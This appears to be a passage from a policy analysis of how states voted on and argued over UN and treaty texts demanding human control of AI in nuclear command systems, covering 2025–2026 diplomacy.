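The allies made their broadest commitment at the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul. South Korea hosted it with the Netherlands, Britain, Kenya and Singapore, according to *UNGA 1C*, the Dutch government's general statement to the First Committee that autumn. Most of the allies endorsed the resulting Blueprint, which includes a clause on human control of every action critical to a nuclear decision. Their support for the Political Declaration is weaker evidence that they back such control, because the declaration had lost its nuclear clause.

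European allies again backed the principle of human control at the 2026 NPT conference, where the European Union welcomed the three-power pledge. Six months earlier, most EU members had abstained on Mexico's text.

The allies do not object to UN work on military AI either, since the Netherlands and South Korea wrote the Assembly's general resolutions on it. In the Dutch government's 2025 statement *UNGA 1C80*, its ambassador told the First Committee that AI could protect civilians and prevent wars "in the right hands", but do the opposite in the wrong ones. A year earlier, in its *UNGA 1C* statement on nuclear weapons, the government called on all nuclear-armed states, not just the five recognised nuclear powers, to discuss doctrine and risk reduction regardless of ongoing conflicts.

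The Netherlands abstained on the resolution on AI in nuclear command, and on both paragraphs that the committee voted on separately, even though these views might have led it to support the text. The remark about right and wrong hands suggests one possible reason. If the effects of AI depend on who uses it and how, a paragraph about its "inherent" faults wrongly places the problem in the technology itself. Dutch diplomats did not make this argument about Mexico's draft.

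### Japan's explanation

Japan was the only abstaining ally to explain its vote. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said on 3 November 2025 that Japan recognised the importance of the subject and valued Mexico's revisions and its efforts to engage states with different views. The delegate said Japan had abstained because of the risks and opportunities of AI and "the need to strike a balance between them". Japan wanted to continue the discussion with Mexico and others, taking a "realistic and pragmatic approach to nuclear disarmament".

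Japan's delegate did not say which opportunities were missing. The preamble already mentioned verifying disarmament, so Japan probably had other benefits in mind.

Japan's votes on individual paragraphs fit this explanation. It abstained on the paragraph about AI's technical faults, which lists only dangers, but supported the one on the 2026 agenda, which contains no claims that need balancing.

Another part of the same speech suggests a second motive. Explaining Japan's vote against the annual resolution on the TPNW, the delegate said the treaty could be the "final passage" to a world without nuclear weapons, but that changing reality required engaging with the states that have them. By that standard, even a well-balanced text that no nuclear-armed state would support was unlikely to change how those states behave. Japan did not say this about Mexico's draft, though its closing appeal for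 pragmatism hints at it.

Japan probably did not object to the request that nuclear-weapon States publish their policies. It has proposed its own disarmament resolution every year since 1994, and when it introduced the 2025 version, it highlighted a new reference to those states' efforts on transparency and accountability.

### The allies that gave no reason

Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Norway and the other NATO members that abstained did not explain their votes, and Reaching Critical Will lists no joint allied statement on the draft. On other texts that autumn, Spain and Australia each delivered an explanation on behalf of a group of states about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands did so about the work of the Conference on Disarmament. The allies may have lacked a common reason for abstaining on Mexico's draft, or they may have seen no need to defend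 a vote that did not block it.

Norway abstained on all three votes, although it was generally willing to disagree with Washington on nuclear questions. For example, Norway and Brazil had sponsored the group of verification experts that the United States opposed.

South Korea's silence is the most surprising. It had hosted the summit that adopted the nuclear clause, and it was later the only ally without nuclear weapons to vote against the paragraph on AI's technical faults. When its delegate spoke on 3 November, he discussed only "Towards a nuclear-weapon-free world", the broad disarmament resolution that all of NATO rejected. He complained that the resolution's tenth operative paragraph in effect created "a third category of state parties in the NPT".

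The treaty recognises only states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The third category was apparently states that have none but rely on an ally's. Of the 35 votes against that paragraph, 28 came from NATO members and one each from Japan, South Korea and Australia, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's list of proposals. South Korea was therefore ready to publicly defend its standing as an ally, but it did not explain its more unusual vote on AI.

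South Korea's vote may have been a mistake. Delegations can have the vote they meant to cast added to the record, but the official list shows no such correction from South Korea. When the full Assembly voted on the paragraph in December, seven states opposed it, one fewer than in committee. South Korea may have changed its vote, but the totals don't show which state did. If the vote was deliberate, the most likely reason is that South Korea promotes the "responsible use" of military AI and disliked a text that described the technology's faults as inherent.

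### Australia's vote in favour

Australia made nearly the same complaint as Japan but voted yes. Its delegate said on 30 October, the day before the vote, that AI is neither good nor bad in itself and that the draft "would have benefited from more balance", according to UN Transcripts. He wanted it to mention opportunities to improve safety and security, and AI's possible role in reducing nuclear risk. Australia was still "pleased to support" the draft.

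It gave two reasons. The first was that the text sent an important signal of demand for human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The delegate recalled a recent speech to the Security Council in which Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, spoke of the importance of human judgement and conscience constraining any such decision. The second was that the text showed nuclear-armed states that the world still expects them to be open about their policies and doctrines, and that this openness can build the trust needed for disarmament.

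Australia described the resolution as covering the decision to use nuclear weapons, although it covers the whole command system. Australia also welcomed the draft's support for commitments that China, France, Britain and the United States had already made. On this reading, a yes vote endorsed what Australia's allies said they were already doing. France, Britain and the United States disagreed and voted no.

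Australia's delegate also urged Mexico to keep engaging the nuclear-weapon States, because they are ultimately responsible for managing the risks. Japan wanted this engagement too, and had similar doubts about the text and similar hopes for the next one, but Australia thought the message was worth supporting in the meantime.

Australia's circumstances may have made that easier. It belongs to a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the South Pacific and takes no part in NATO's nuclear planning. Japan is also outside NATO, but it lies close to China, North Korea and Russia, so it has more reason to avoid appearing to doubt the American guarantee. Neither government mentioned these factors.

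Australia does not regularly break with other allies on nuclear texts. When Singapore asked who had requested the separate vote on the "third category" paragraph, the committee's chair said it was Australia, according to the United Nations transcript. Australia then voted against the paragraph, along with Japan, South Korea and most of NATO.

### Working paper 32

Less than four months after the Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution, several allies had a chance to propose their own wording in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (working paper 32, dated 25 March 2026). The initiative is a group of 12 states from several regions. Six had voted for Mexico's draft in committee (Australia, Chile, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates) and six had abstained (Canada, Germany, Japan,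 the Netherlands, Poland and Türkiye).

The twelve did not mention artificial intelligence or human control. The closest item in their list of 11 subjects relevant to reducing nuclear risk was "Minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". AI is presumably one of these technologies, but reducing vulnerabilities is a different aim from keeping people in charge. For example, a fully automatic launch system that nobody could hack would satisfy this item but violate Resolution 80/23.

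Other items on the list would help with a false alarm whether or not AI caused it. They include taking weapons off high alert, setting up communication lines that would work in a crisis, and preventing accidental use. The twelve also credited other groups with drawing attention to risk reduction, among them the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states that Sweden launched in 2019.

The table compares the paper with the text that the UN General Assembly had adopted.

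| Subject | Working paper 32 | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | Not named; "disruptive new technologies" only | Human control and oversight demanded |
| Nuclear doctrine | Should be public and accessible | Policies on AI in nuclear command should be published |
| Size of arsenals | Numbers, types and status of warheads | Not requested |
| Follow-up | Reports by nuclear-weapon States in 2028, stocktaking in 2030 | A place on the Assembly's 2026 agenda |

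The paper is far weaker on AI than the resolution but stronger on openness in general, which narrows the possible reasons for abstaining. In it, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and Türkiye asked nuclear-weapon States to publish their doctrines and details of their arsenals, so they had no objection in principle to the resolution's milder request. They also accepted the resolution's view of disarmament, since the paper calls total elimination the "only absolute guarantee" against nuclear use and says risk reduction is no substitute for it.

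Such proposals arguably carry little political risk for an ally at an NPT conference, where any nuclear-weapon State can block them, whereas a yes vote in the Assembly is an immediate public break with Washington, London and Paris. This difference concerns the consequences of supporting the text rather than its content.

On 1 December 2025, the Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, on AI, and decided to set up the group of experts on verification. The twelve welcomed the group of experts but did not mention the resolution. Mexico had helped write the resolution, so the omission cannot mean that all twelve were uninterested. They had split evenly in committee, so they may have had no common position to record. They may also simply have reused old wording, because they say that most of their recommendations come from earlier papers.

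The conference president's early drafts called for human control of nuclear weapons, which went further than the twelve had, but the final text did not include that wording.

### Alliance loyalty and objections to the text

The allies' complaint about balance was more than an excuse for abstaining. Switzerland, which belongs to no alliance, also abstained on the paragraph about AI's faults and gave more precise reasons than any ally. Its delegate said the paragraph seemed to confuse general digital risks, such as intrusion, with weaknesses specific to AI. He added that it might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

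Switzerland and Australia still voted for the resolution, so something other than doubts about balance must have led 31 states to abstain. Those doubts also don't explain why 28 allies withheld their support from the agenda paragraph.

The obvious alternative reason for abstaining is loyalty to the three nuclear-armed allies, which all voted no and then issued a joint explanation. By abstaining, an ally could avoid contradicting them without voting against a principle it had endorsed in Seoul. Ukraine, Georgia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which are not covered by the American guarantee but hope for closer ties with NATO, also abstained.

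But allies do not always vote with their protectors. The table, based on the official roll call, shows how they voted on five nuclear texts at the committee's meeting on 31 October.

| Draft resolution | United States | Britain and France | Other 29 NATO members | Japan | South Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East | No | Yes | All yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
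| Risk of proliferation in the Middle East | No | Abstained | 11 yes, 18 abstained | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
| Meeting on aid to victims of nuclear weapons | Abstained | No | All yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI in nuclear command | No | No | All abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| Towards a nuclear-weapon-free world | No | No | All no | Abstained | No | Abstained |

The resolution on aid to victims is the most useful comparison. Britain and France voted against it and the third nuclear-armed ally did not support it, but all 32 of the other allies voted yes. If those 32 were simply deferring to the nuclear-armed allies, at least some would have abstained.

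The allies seem to have voted according to how directly a resolution affected the forces that protect them. They felt free to disagree with the nuclear powers about the Middle East or about help for people harmed by past nuclear explosions. They joined the nuclear powers, or came close to doing so, when a resolution challenged the role of nuclear weapons in their defence. Mexico's draft fell between these cases because it asked for safer command of the weapons while repeatedly calling for their elimination, and most allies abstained.

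Most US allies abstained partly out of loyalty and partly out of self-interest. If an enemy came to doubt that the American command system would work in a war, the allies would be among the first in danger. Some have a more direct stake. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye are widely reported to host American nuclear bombs, so part of the network that Mexico wanted under human oversight may run through their bases.

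The roll call does not show whether NATO governments agreed on their vote beforehand or each reached it alone. Most of the allies had endorsed the need for human control in Seoul, and their votes are not evidence that they doubt it. Belgium voted for the agenda paragraph even though it reportedly hosts nuclear weapons, so a stake in the weapons did not determine every ally's choice.

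## Non-nuclear states that want stronger wording

Japan abstained on Mexico's draft because it wanted a better balance between the risks and benefits of AI. Other governments voted for the draft but wanted more than Mexico had asked for. They agree that humans must control nuclear weapons as long as the weapons exist, but they disagree about what to demand next. Some also worry that a rule requiring human control could make the weapons look acceptable.

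### Mexico's case for acting through the Assembly

Mexico's delegate presented the draft to the First Committee on 30 October 2025 and said that governments at disarmament meetings had often raised the danger of AI in nuclear command. According to UN Transcripts, he welcomed those that had spoken up, including the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. He said the General Assembly had to start addressing the subject because doing nothing would increase the risk of catastrophe.

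This explains why states should act, but not why they should act in the Assembly. One reason he did not mention is that all nine nuclear-armed states belong to it, while India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT. Another is that no single state can block a resolution there, so Mexico could put a demand for human control on record despite nine votes against. It could not have done so at an NPT conference, which decides by consensus. But the nuclear-armed states can ignore an Assembly resolution.

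Mexico also had an answer to the complaint that its text neglected the benefits of AI. In the committee's debate that October, it said governments should "avoid a narrative of the benefits of artificial intelligence for military purposes". It argued that talk of efficiency encourages "more efficient militarization" instead of preventing conflict. Acheson (2025) quotes the speech in *Tech Won't Save Us*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will. The speech helps explain why Mexico's text praised AI as a tool for verifying disarmament but did not mention better missile warning.

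A Mexican disarmament diplomat, Braulio Fausto, sounded more flexible a year later. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports his remarks at a forum held by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in New York on 29 November 2026. He warned that AI could leave leaders less time to deliberate and could feed bias and disinformation into military responses, but acknowledged that it might improve situational awareness and identify threats more accurately. If Mexico put those benefits into a future draft, it would answer the only objection that Britain, France and the United States gave for their votes. However, Fausto's remarks on a campaigners' panel are weak evidence that Mexico plans to do so.

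### From published doctrine to a ban on AI

The demands for stronger wording range from a public statement to the removal of AI. The table sets out what each would require.

| Demand | What a nuclear-armed state would have to do | Could it keep an AI missile-warning tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a national doctrine | State publicly that humans remain in control | Yes |
| Commit to control of the whole command system | Keep people in charge from warning to launch | Yes, under supervision |
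| Accept a legally binding rule | Obey a treaty and answer to its other parties | Depends on the treaty |
| Keep AI out of nuclear weapon systems | Remove such software or never install it | No |

The Assembly has already asked nuclear-weapon States to publish their doctrines, but a short statement of principle might not satisfy New Zealand. It voted for Mexico's draft, and in the speech thanking Mexico, on 3 November 2025, it criticised the transparency section of Japan's annual disarmament resolution. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the nuclear-weapon States were engaging more on transparency but had yet to take new steps, such as releasing more "numerical and qualitative information" about their weapons. By that standard, a government that promised human control would also need to describe the checks behind it.

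In explaining its yes vote, Zimbabwe (2025) called for "total and uncompromised human control" of the whole system and said computers should never be in a position to make launch decisions. It also asked for protection against "mistaken, accidental or malicious" commands involving AI. That would cover a hostile program that forged a launch order, which a state's promise about its own use of AI can easily miss. The word "uncompromised" is harder to apply. A leader who relies on an AI summary of radar data has arguably given up a little control, so a strict reader could take the demand as a ban on AI, though Zimbabwe did not ask for one.

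Egypt wanted the draft to cover more than nuclear command. Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition, though he did not say which passages he missed, and spoke of risks from AI in "the entire lifecycle of nuclear weapons". That lifecycle would include designing and maintaining warheads as well as launching them. An AI program that wrongly passed an ageing warhead as safe could contribute to an accident even if it had no role in the command system. Egypt also called for an urgent discussion based on scientific evidence, but it did not propose a panel on AI similar to the UN's scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which began work in 2025.

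Iran's wording sounded just as firm but covered less. Its delegate said the draft rightly stressed meaningful human control over nuclear decision-making, which "must never be delegated to autonomous systems". *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Cambodia made a similar point at the 2026 NPT conference, saying that states cannot delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. China, India, Pakistan and the United States have all said that humans should take this decision, so "never" adds little to what they have promised. Iran may want more, since it hoped later versions of the resolution would include its own proposals, but it did not describe them in its explanation of vote.

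Switzerland wanted the text to be more precise. Its delegate said that Mexico had not considered what is specific to human control in the nuclear field or set out concretely how the follow-up work should proceed. He gave no examples, but one is that nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, whereas the operator of a conventional drone can often call off an attack, so control has to come earlier. Another is that engineers cannot test a warning system against a real nuclear attack. A useful definition might therefore specify who must check an alarm, against what evidence, and whether that person can stop it from going further.

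These supporters also disagreed about how serious the danger is. Egypt and Zimbabwe disputed the word "possible" in the resolution's title and said the risks were real. Switzerland thought one paragraph might exaggerate them. A new draft that satisfied Switzerland on this point would move further from what Egypt and Zimbabwe wanted.

None of these five governments asked for a treaty on AI in nuclear command when explaining its vote. The UN General Assembly record lists Austria, which has pressed for binding rules on autonomous weapons, as an original sponsor of Mexico's draft, but the draft did not call for treaty negotiations. The Non-Aligned Movement does want binding law on nuclear weapons themselves, and its annual Assembly resolution calls for a comprehensive convention that would lead to their destruction.

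Parties to the TPNW already have a binding rule of this kind, because the treaty forbids them to possess nuclear weapons under any form of control. It also forbids them to assist anyone in activities it bans. On a natural reading, a party would have to stop a company on its territory from supplying AI for another country's nuclear command system. Governments have not emphasized this point in the debate about human control, although it is one of the few ways states without nuclear weapons could affect how the technology spreads.

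Campaigners come closest to demanding that states keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. In *We Can Build Bunkers for the "Balance of Terror"*, Acheson (2025) notes that Mexico's text does not necessarily rule out putting AI into nuclear command. Acheson also criticises the text for praising AI's possible use in disarmament while ignoring the harm AI does elsewhere, but still urges every state to vote yes. In the later editorial, Acheson rejects the idea that "responsible" use can solve the problem, arguing that bias and false outputs are inherent in the technology.

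Mozambique shared much of this alarm. Acheson quotes its delegate as saying that decision-support algorithms "now permeate early-warning and command systems", and that most existing safeguards predate such technology. Mozambique asked for meaningful human control but did not call for the algorithms to be removed, perhaps because it doubted that anyone could verify their removal. A government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons may also see little point in campaigning to remove AI from them.

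At the 2026 NPT conference, these differences mattered less. The Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico and Switzerland all endorsed some version of the wording on human control before it was cut from the draft. The first draft also included measures against the "entanglement of conventional and strategic forces", according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, but the final draft omitted these too. Entanglement occurs when the same satellites or networks serve both kinds of force, as they would if the Pentagon linked its conventional and nuclear systems.

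### The fear of making nuclear weapons look acceptable

Rules on how to keep nuclear weapons can imply that there is an acceptable way to keep them. New Zealand made this kind of objection to Japan's disarmament resolution, which expressed concern about "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric". Its delegate said the phrase suggested that nuclear rhetoric could be responsible. Equatorial Guinea told the same meeting that no nuclear weapons were responsible or acceptable, and that a bomb causes devastation however it is launched. Earlier in the session, Malaysia had urged states to resist claims that nuclear weapons "can be responsibly possessed and judiciously wielded".

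None of these remarks was about Mexico's draft, but the reasoning applies to it. If governments present AI as the danger, an arsenal run entirely by people may start to look safe. Opponents of nuclear weapons have good reason to resist that conclusion, because people ordered the only two nuclear attacks in war, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and both would have satisfied a rule that a human must decide. A nuclear-armed state could also point to its record on human control when other governments ask why it has not disarmed.

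According to Depp, this worry was one reason the United States had to drop the nuclear clause from the Political Declaration in 2023.

The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) has a related fear, that nuclear-weapon states will put off disarmament until they judge the world stable enough. Early drafts of the 2026 NPT document described risk reduction as a step towards eliminating nuclear weapons, but the final draft called it "strategic risk reduction". The coalition said this change "opened the door for more conditionalities at the will of nuclear-weapon states". Mexico also objected when the drafts replaced a reference to the consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons with one to the consequences of "nuclear war". It said this trivialised the use of nuclear weapons, because the known humanitarian harm came from two bombs and thousands of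 tests, not from a nuclear war.

The coalition also blames alliances for some of the pressure on leaders to decide quickly. In 2025 its annual resolution, "Towards a nuclear-weapon-free world", linked extended deterrence to "hastening nuclear decision-making". The three Western nuclear powers denied the link. If the coalition is right, a leader could still face pressure to defend an ally quickly, even with a human in charge of nuclear weapons.

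Supporters of human-control wording can reply that regulating something does not mean approving of it. Norway, which abstained on Mexico's draft, made this argument about outer space during the same session, saying that applying humanitarian law to space "does not legitimize the use of force" there. Similarly, a state that asks others to keep their nuclear weapons under human control could still want those weapons destroyed. It would suffer from an accidental nuclear war as much as anyone, so it has good reason to want better safeguards while the weapons exist.

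Resolution 80/23 includes this reply in two phrases. The words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" mean that human control applies only until states disarm. The statement that risk reduction measures "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament" prevents a state from presenting human control as meeting its duty to disarm. Zimbabwe also told the committee that it voted yes "not as a license" for any use or threat of nuclear weapons. Iran said that risk reduction could not replace genuine disarmament.

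The phrases make it harder to cite the resolution as approval of nuclear weapons, but they put little pressure on states to disarm. "Pending" sets no date, so a state could comply with the resolution indefinitely without dismantling a warhead. Zimbabwe seems to have seen this problem, because it said that elimination should not be "a mere prospect in the distant horizon" and that states should answer for their progress at NPT conferences. Britain, France and the United States have accepted both phrases elsewhere while continuing to rely on nuclear weapons.

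### Whether the disarmament language costs support

Nuclear-armed states and their allies have a practical argument against this approach. Only governments with nuclear weapons can change how they control those weapons, so a text without their consent may change nothing. If the text also condemns the policy their defence relies on, these states have to reject it or accept a position they oppose, even when they agree with the sentence on human control.

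On 31 October 2025, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a similar argument about other resolutions. They said several disarmament texts, including the New Agenda Coalition's, contained language "incompatible with our security considerations". They preferred gradual steps that other states could verify and that preserved stability. South Korea called the coalition's approach divisive, and Japan's appeal for engagement with nuclear-armed states rests on similar reasoning.

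None of the nuclear-armed states that explained their votes on Mexico's draft gave its disarmament language as a reason. They may have avoided the subject because objecting to the word "elimination" looks bad, so the language could still have influenced their votes. Even so, Mexico has little reason to expect that dropping it would win their support. The United States and Russia also voted against the Assembly's resolution on military AI in general, which did not deal specifically with nuclear weapons. At the NPT conference, Russia objected to a sentence on human control as unnecessary, even though Sethi and Samudra consider that sentence softer than Mexico's resolution.

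If Mexico removed the language, it could also lose votes on its own side. Zimbabwe said it supported the resolution on the understanding that the text did not license nuclear weapons, and it might not have supported a text without that assurance. Brazil gave a more general reason not to wait for the nuclear-armed states. At the 2026 NPT conference, it said there was no such thing as "a perfect political context" for disarmament, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026).

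The allies are a more promising audience than the nuclear-armed states. Most of them endorsed human control in the 2024 REAIM Blueprint, which mentioned a world without nuclear weapons only briefly. A shorter disarmament passage in the Assembly resolution might have persuaded a few more allies to vote yes. Delegations could test this by asking for a separate vote on the demand for human control, which nobody did in 2025.

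### The first TPNW review conference

Parties to the TPNW, by contrast, could write about human control without the agreement of any nuclear-armed state. They held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The Associated Press counted 75 parties, 26 states that had signed but not ratified the treaty, and 46 observers, for a total of 147 of the UN's 193 members.

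Accounts differ on which US allies attended. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan as absent. But Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them"), a Japanese campaigner's newsletter, links to an earlier issue with a headline about the deputy speaker of Australia's lower house taking part as an observer, so Democracy Now!'s list is probably wrong about Australia. Setsuko Thurlow, a survivor of the Hiroshima bombing, criticized Japan's absence, telling the ICAN forum that her country had a special responsibility to share the survivors' experience.

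The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The declaration's title, which Kawasaki gives in Japanese, translates roughly as strengthening the treaty's implementation amid global instability, rising nuclear risks and imminent nuclear threats.

The parties warned that using AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could raise the risks of nuclear weapons. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their mention of early warning makes clear that they included the satellites and radars used to detect an attack, whereas Resolution 80/23 refers only to command, control and communications. The press accounts mention no call to exclude AI from these systems. Even states that have banned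 nuclear weapons for themselves seem to have settled for human control over AI in other states' arsenals.

Fiji and Mongolia, both parties to the treaty, also joined the consensus on the declaration, after abstaining on Mexico's draft a year earlier. Consensus does not prove that they liked every sentence. They may have found the wording easier to accept at a meeting with no nuclear-armed state present.

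This declaration is hard to read as approval of nuclear weapons in human hands. According to the Associated Press, it says that immediately ending reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines "is imperative". Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes its criticism of "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". This wording does more than "pending the total elimination" to address the fear of legitimising the weapons. But no nuclear-armed state could endorse the declaration without rejecting its own defence policy, although the parties promised dialogue with states outside the treaty.

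Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, argued that the absent governments were paying attention to the conference. She noted that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had expanded compensation for victims of its own tests. She said both governments knew that help for victims was a key issue for the conference. Neither step concerned AI or nuclear command, and the timing alone does not prove that the conference caused them.

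In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), an Arms Control Association statement to the conference, Libby Flatoff said the TPNW had not put enough pressure on nuclear-weapon States to disarm. She urged the treaty's parties to work together in bilateral contacts and in other bodies, including the UN Security Council. On AI, she wanted them to insist that a human stay in the loop, and to demand that the five nuclear-weapon States begin technical talks and report regularly on their progress. The talks would develop "operational best practices" for AI in nuclear systems and in military systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

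Such talks could supply much of the detail that Switzerland found missing, and including shared systems would address entanglement. But the talks would need the cooperation of the governments that boycotted the conference. Some TPNW parties might also be uncomfortable with the proposal, because best practices for AI in nuclear forces come close to the idea of responsible possession that Malaysia asked states to resist.
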